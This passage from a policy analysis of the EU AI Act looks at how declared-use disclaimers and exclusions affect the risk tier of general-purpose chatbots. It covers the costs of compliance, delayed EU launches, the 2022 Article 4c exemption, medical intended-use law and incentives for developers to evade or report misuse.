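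In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the prediction treated the study's highest costs as typical, although many companies already do part of what the Act requires.

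Neither estimate fits a general-purpose chatbot well. Both predate ChatGPT, and the Commission's study expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. A default rule that covered broadly marketed systems could raise that share. Testing a product for every use on the Act's list also costs more than testing it for one. The per-system figures also omit the benefits people lose if a company delays its product or leaves the market.

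The choice of tier could depend on this lost benefit. In the example, the higher tier's duties cost society 30 units. If they cost less than 16, even a regulator who ignored ambiguity would choose that tier. The case against making the higher tier the default therefore depends on costs well above the Commission's estimates for paperwork and checks.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Some AI products have reached Europe late or temporarily left it, but the best-documented cases involve other laws.

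| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international release | Data protection |
| Meta AI | Meta postponed the assistant in June 2024 and launched it in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU in spring 2025, five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |

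Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT there after adding information and controls for users. The Irish authority raised questions about Bard and about Meta's plan to train its models on public posts. Apple blamed its delay in releasing Apple Intelligence in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their features to competitors.

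These cases show that European law can delay AI products by months. They don't measure the effect of a higher risk tier, because none of the high-risk duties applied at the time. Companies might hold products back in anticipation of those duties, but their own explanations are weak evidence, because a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it. A late release can also result from missing language support or a shortage of computing power. A fair account would also weigh the delays' benefits, such as better privacy controls, against the lost use.

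### Signs that a default is too strict

A regulator could check whether the high-risk duties delay products by comparing release dates in the EU and similar markets. If the gap grew after December 2027 for products in the higher tier, but not for similar products outside it, the duties would be the likely cause. The regulator would also need to know what people used in the meantime, because a delay does little harm if they already had a good substitute and a lot if the product was the first of its kind. It should also count products that companies cancelled or sold only for narrower uses, since these don't appear in a list of delays.

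The regulator could judge the benefit of these duties partly by how often the required assessments uncover serious faults that companies then fix. If hundreds of assessments produced only extra documents, it would have a strong reason to relax the duties. It could also assess a random sample of standard-tier products and compare the number of serious faults, to check whether the line between the tiers is in the right place.

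Evidence about p itself would take longer to collect. In the example, the higher tier reduces the damage from a harmful use but not its probability, so systems in either tier provide evidence. The regulator would need to observe 79 comparable, independent systems, with no harmful use spreading from any of them, to be 95% confident that p was below 3.75%. But there are few leading chatbots, and they may not be independent, because one method of misuse may work on several. The regulator would have to rely partly on smaller incidents and near misses, which companies can conceal unless the law requires reporting.

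## How developers respond when declared uses set the tier

Companies can hide incidents, and if declared uses set the tier, they can also change their tier by rewriting a document. A declared use is a developer's statement of what its system is or isn't for, regardless of how people actually use it. The statement is very easy to change, so its value as evidence depends on what happens to a company when its customers ignore it.

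### The price of a disclaimer

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that some employers use to rank job applicants. The company can comply with the higher tier at a cost of 30 units, or block the high-risk uses with filters and account checks for 20. It can also disclaim those uses in its terms of service without blocking them, which costs 1 unit plus a fine of 100 if the authorities catch it. (These figures are invented and include only costs to the company, not to society.) If q is the chance of being caught, disclaiming has an expected cost of 1 + 100q, so it is the cheapest option when q is below 19%.

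| Response | Cost if q is 5% | Cost if q is 19% | Cost if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the higher tier | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Block high-risk uses | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only disclaim them | 6 | 20 | 31 |

With these figures the company never complies, because blocking is always cheaper than complying. But if blocking also costs the company 15 units in lost high-risk customers, the total cost of blocking rises to 35. The company then disclaims until q reaches 29% and complies above that.

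A fine can make up for weak detection only if it is very large. If q is 5%, the fine must exceed 380 units before blocking becomes cheaper than an empty disclaimer. The AI Act caps fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, a 5% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of 0.15% of turnover.

An empty disclaimer moves a system to the standard tier without changing how people use it. In the two-tier example, p stays at 2% on average, and if the wide misuse model is right, society ends up at −55, compared with 39 under the higher tier. A regulator who believed the disclaimer would also underestimate p for the next product.

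Real restrictions lower p. If they halve it under both models, the standard tier's average value rises from 80 to 90. But restrictions can stop useful work, since a filter that blocks an employer who compares CVs may also block a careers adviser. If the same restrictions remove 12 units of value from legitimate use, the average falls to 78. Society is then slightly worse off than with no restrictions, even though the company has honestly earned the lighter tier.

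A company can also avoid finding out what its customers do. Suppose q is 10% for a company that has never studied its customers, so its empty disclaimer has an expected cost of 11. A study would cost 2 units, and the resulting records would raise q to 40%. The company's cheapest option would then be to block the high-risk uses, bringing its total cost, including the study, to 22. It therefore saves 11 units by not doing the study, and the regulator loses the evidence it most needs.

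### The exemption of 2022

The EU has already debated exemptions for declared use. A Council draft in late 2021 would have left general-purpose systems outside the AI Act until someone used them for a regulated purpose. A year later, the Council had taken almost the opposite position.

Article 4b of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system. For these systems, any reference to intended purpose meant possible use. This was an explicit capability test, and BSA now says paragraph 12 introduces a test of the same kind. The final Act doesn't contain the Article 4b test, so the law's history gives BSA some support.

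Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b's duties if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information that came with the system. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion was not justified if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard about misuse had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to stop it.

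The clause about sufficient reasons was hard to apply. Anyone who makes a capable chatbot has reason to think somebody may misuse it, so on a strict reading the exemption was useless for the products it was meant for. On a looser reading, the exemption depended on how much the company had chosen to find out about possible misuse.

OpenAI raised this problem in a white paper for EU officials. A company statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* dates the paper to September 2022, when the exemption was still in an earlier draft. OpenAI believed it would qualify for the exemption. It told officials that it reviewed sign-ups, restricted what customers could build and generally disallowed most uses classed as high-risk in the draft law. For example, it would not support a customer using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support one using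 it to suggest text for job advertisements.

OpenAI objected that the misuse clause could encourage providers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks", because a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to expect any. It proposed replacing the clause with one that let a provider keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against the risks.

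OpenAI was right about the incentive in the example above, but its solution was weaker because it rewarded effort rather than results. A company could discover that thousands of employers were ranking applicants with its model, take measures that an authority considered reasonable, and stay exempt even if most of the employers continued ranking applicants this way. OpenAI also had a stake in its proposal, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

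PYMNTS reports that OpenAI successfully argued against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk. At least on the exemption, the company did not get what it asked for, since the Council's November text kept the misuse clause and did not require periodic assessments.

In April 2023, a group of researchers opposed the exemption in the *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), which more than 50 people and organisations signed. In its summary, AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, the group argues that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, because responsibility would then fall entirely on companies further down the supply chain, which lack the resources, access and ability to deal with all the risks. For the same reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the negotiators in October to leave Article 4c out of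 the final law (*An EU AI Act that works for people and society*, 2023).

Both groups wrote as if a disclaimer would have been enough, although the Council's text also required good faith and action against misuse. Those conditions would have been hard to enforce because an authority would have had to prove what a company had reason to believe. The point about access holds even if a company is sincere, because an employer can obey every condition in a contract and still have no way to examine the data behind the model.

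### What an exclusion is still worth

The negotiators dropped Article 4c, but a smaller exemption remains in Article 25(2). If a maker has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it need not help a company that makes that change anyway.

The Omnibus expanded this privilege, as the wording before and after it in *Article 25* shows. The original text released a maker that excludes high-risk uses from "the obligation to hand over the documentation". The amended text also releases it from having to cooperate with the new provider. The same amendment spelled out what cooperation involves, so makers that don't exclude high-risk uses now have clearer duties, and an exclusion saves more work than before.

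The three texts treat an exclusion quite differently.

| | Council text of 2022 | Article 25(2) today | Draft paragraph 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exclusion must be like | Explicit, complete and in good faith | Clearly specified | Clear, concrete and consistent across all materials |
| What it saves the maker | The adapted high-risk duties | Helping a customer who becomes the provider | High-risk classification |
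| If the maker has reason to expect misuse | The exclusion can fail | No stated effect | No stated effect on a consistent exclusion |
| If misuse comes to light | The maker must act | No stated duty | No stated duty |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to build a recruiting tool, which ranks a batch of CVs against a job description and returns a shortlist. Because the company has changed the chatbot's purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot's maker has ruled out such changes, the company has all of the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. CERRE received support for the paper from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

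Article 25(4) may help the recruiter. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, access and other assistance the suppliers will give. Its only exception is for open-source components other than general-purpose models, so it doesn't exempt suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in*, reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Article 25(4), as amended, now mentions AI models.

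But a supplier that doesn't want to sign such an agreement can refuse the customer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from high-risk users if they find the duties uncertain or excessive. He thinks this could be especially harmful because AI can do a lot of good in high-risk fields such as medical treatment. His paper had the same corporate supporters, who would benefit from lighter duties, but the incentive he describes is real, because a supplier gains little from one hospital and may have to explain its model in detail to the hospital's software company.

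Paragraph 12 closes part of the gap that the 2022 critics feared. An authority can easily catch a company whose terms of service forbid what its website promotes, because anyone can compare the two. For such a company, q could be well above 19%, and an empty disclaimer would no longer be worthwhile.

Paragraph 12 does much less about a company whose materials are consistent. Suppose a chatbot's maker removes recruiters from its advertisements, excludes recruitment in every document and changes nothing else. Employers who already know that the chatbot can rank applicants may keep using it to do so. Paragraph 12 compares the company's materials with one another, not with its customers' behaviour, so q is close to zero for this company. The misuse clause of 2022 could have applied if someone had shown that the company expected the misuse.

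Authorities could go somewhat further, for instance by treating a special price for personnel departments as part of the product's positioning. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could explain when an exclusion is clear enough to release a company from cooperating. Article 80 gives authorities a procedure for systems whose providers have wrongly classified them as not high-risk. But CERRE connects that procedure with the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3), whereas the chatbot's maker would argue that hiring was never among the product's purposes.

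### How medical law infers intended use

Regulators of medical products have dealt with declared uses that suit the maker for much longer. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or certain other medical purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for the maker's "objective intent", which it can infer from the label but also from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

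The circumstances of a sale can be enough on their own to show a product's intended use. In a 2001 case, prosecutors charged people who had sold balloons of nitrous oxide outside a rock concert. The sellers hadn't labeled the balloons or made any claims about them, but a federal court accepted that the setting could show what they intended buyers to do with the gas. Under such a rule, a chatbot maker that sold mainly to recruiters could hardly rely on having said nothing about hiring.

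A 2021 amendment to US law also stops regulators from concluding that a company intends an unapproved use of an approved device merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. This addresses the problem OpenAI described by protecting companies that keep track of their customers. But the amendment covers cases where the FDA has already examined the product for some other use and a trained professional chooses the new one, and neither is generally true of a chatbot.

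Whether a measurement feature is regulated as a medical device still depends partly on how its maker presents it. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness band, that its feature for estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised medical device, although the company described it as a wellness feature. But in January 2026 the agency revised its guidance so that some wearable products can report blood pressure without being regulated as devices, provided their makers offer the figure only for wellness, not diagnosis.

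Chatbot makers use similar wording. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same month, it said the product would support medical care rather than replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many of those questions are presumably about exercise or how to read a medical bill, but with that many people asking, some will describe a symptom and ask what is wrong with them, whatever purpose the company declares.

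Medical disclaimers in models' answers have meanwhile become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and counted the answers that included a disclaimer. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

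The figures show that a formal statement about a product's purpose can stay in place while the product behaves more and more like a medical adviser. A regulator who reads only the terms of service would miss the change. Paragraph 12 includes the provider's "overall presentation", which could arguably cover the product's answers, but the draft doesn't mention answers. The figures don't prove that companies dropped the warnings to win medical users. Developers may have trained their models to avoid repetitive phrases, and a warning in every answer may do little good if people stop reading it.

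European courts may be less willing than American ones to look past a maker's stated purpose. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a device for recording human brain activity was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose. Chatbot makers could cite that judgment against a broad reading of paragraph 12. The judgment would help them less if their materials were inconsistent, because those materials count as evidence of intent under paragraph 12.

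### Policies that permit high-risk uses with conditions

In 2022 OpenAI described its rules as excluding most high-risk uses. The October 2025 version of its usage policies, to which it refers European customers, instead prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The list of areas looks much like Annex III and includes employment, education, credit, migration and law enforcement.

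But an employer who lets the chatbot rank 200 applicants and then reads the top 20 files seems to comply with the policy's requirement for human review. Under the AI Act, a system for evaluating candidates can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that permits these uses with review therefore hasn't ruled them out, and paragraph 12 would probably put its chatbot in the higher tier.

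Anthropic's policy of September 2025 similarly requires review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that AI is involved, in fields such as health care, finance and employment. These requirements apply when the model's output goes to consumers, but not to dealings between businesses.

A policy that requires human review may protect people better than a flat prohibition that nobody enforces. An employer may follow an instruction to use human review but ignore a ban on using the system for hiring. Paragraph 12 gives companies a reason to replace the instruction with the ban, since only excluding the use keeps a broadly marketed system out of the higher tier. The Commission could reduce this problem by accepting an exclusion only with some evidence that it is enforced. Published usage studies can't provide that evidence, because their categories don't show whether a message affects somebody's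 job.

Dantas rejects the argument that providers can't constrain their models, and OpenAI's 2022 paper partly supports him. The company told officials that it could review customers and stop repeated abuse because customers reached GPT-3 through its servers. Such oversight works best for a business customer with an account and a recognisable product. It works less well for an employee who pastes two CVs into a consumer chatbot, and not at all for a downloaded model.

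### Who makes the product safe

An exclusion also determines who has to do the safety work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this division in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in a technology's performance and safety. A specialist then adapts it to a particular field and can improve both. The two bargain beforehand over how to share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

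They find that a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. The developer can do less because it knows the specialist will have to reach the minimum anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that without regulation the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the specialist 4, for a total of 10. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 8. If the developer cuts its contribution to 2, the specialist adds 6 to comply, and the total falls to 8.

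A high enough standard avoids this, since the product can't legally fall below it. Laufer and his co-authors also find that suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off than they would be without regulation. Each would like to invest more in safety if it could be sure the other would too, and the law gives them that assurance.

In the EU, an effective exclusion produces the risky arrangement described in the model. The high-risk duties fall on the recruiter, and the chatbot's maker need not cooperate. Whether this reduces safety depends on how demanding those duties are, which nobody will know before December 2027. The maker of a leading AI model has separate duties for systemic risk, but these do little for an applicant unfairly left off a shortlist.

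The model assumes that strict penalties make companies obey the standard, so it leaves out empty disclaimers, which would weaken the case for relying on a standard for either company. Its result is also theoretical, and no one has measured how much developers reduce their own safety work when their customers are regulated.

### Rules that are harder to evade

When the tier depends on capability or reach, developers gain nothing from an empty disclaimer, but they may also gain nothing from real restrictions. In the example, a company must pay 30 units for the higher tier whatever it does, so it has no reason to spend another 20 on blocking. To preserve the incentive, the regulator would have to lighten some duties for companies that can show their restrictions work.

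These triggers also suit some duties better than others. A regulator can require the developer of any widely used or highly capable system to report incidents, since that duty doesn't depend on what the system is for, but an auditor still needs a particular use to test.

Duties could instead begin when a high-risk use becomes visible. A recent model is the EU's ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's June summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that when such images are a foreseeable but unintended result, the provider needs state-of-the-art safeguards that demonstrably prevent them or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that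 others report, as far as is reasonable given how it released the system.

This rule depends on whether the safeguards work, so a disclaimer alone achieves nothing. For AI in regulated products, however, the same law relies on the purpose the provider declares. Under recital 7, a component has a safety function only if that is its intended purpose "as determined by the provider", and features for convenience or user assistance don't count. A manufacturer could therefore sometimes avoid the high-risk category by describing a borderline feature as assistance.

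A rule for hiring would also be harder to apply than the ban on images. An illegal image is recognisable whoever asked for it, but a comparison of two CVs might fall under the rule for one user and not for another. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which the personnel department uses to summarise CVs while people rank the candidates. If that were enough to trigger the high-risk duties, many ordinary employers would become providers.

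The regulator could concentrate on signs of systematic use. CERRE's recruiting tool would repeatedly send batches of CVs with the same engineered instructions. The chatbot's maker could notice this without studying individual conversations, then ask the customer what the tool was for. An occasional request from a personnel officer would not prompt such a question. This rule would miss some high-risk uses, but it would catch those that affect the most people.

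AI agents will make even this difficult. CERRE points out that an agent with access to a company's systems may contribute to a high-risk purpose without anyone choosing that use. Schnurr adds that agents connect to outside services while they run, so the owner of a search engine may not know that a high-risk system depends on it. In such cases nobody has declared the use, and the organisation running the agent is probably the only one that can observe what it did.

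Duties that depend on observed use give companies another reason not to observe. A regulator can counter this by holding a company responsible for what reasonable checks would have revealed, and by asking employers, banks and schools what they use. It can also protect companies that report what they find. Suppose a company in the example pays no fine for a high-risk use that it reports promptly, but must spend 5 units on restricting that use. With 1 for the disclaimer and 2 for the study, it would spend 8 in all, less than the 11 it would expect to pay if it didn't look.

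The protection works only if someone other than the company might discover the use. If the chance of discovery, q, is below 7% for a company that doesn't look, staying ignorant is still cheaper, so the regulator needs to run its own surveys and collect complaints from the people affected.

American aviation has used a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. For AI, the protection likewise shouldn't apply to uses that the company promoted or had already promised to stop. It should waive the fine but not the duties, because a company that reports that thousands of employers are ranking applicants with its chatbot has shown that its exclusion of that use doesn't work.
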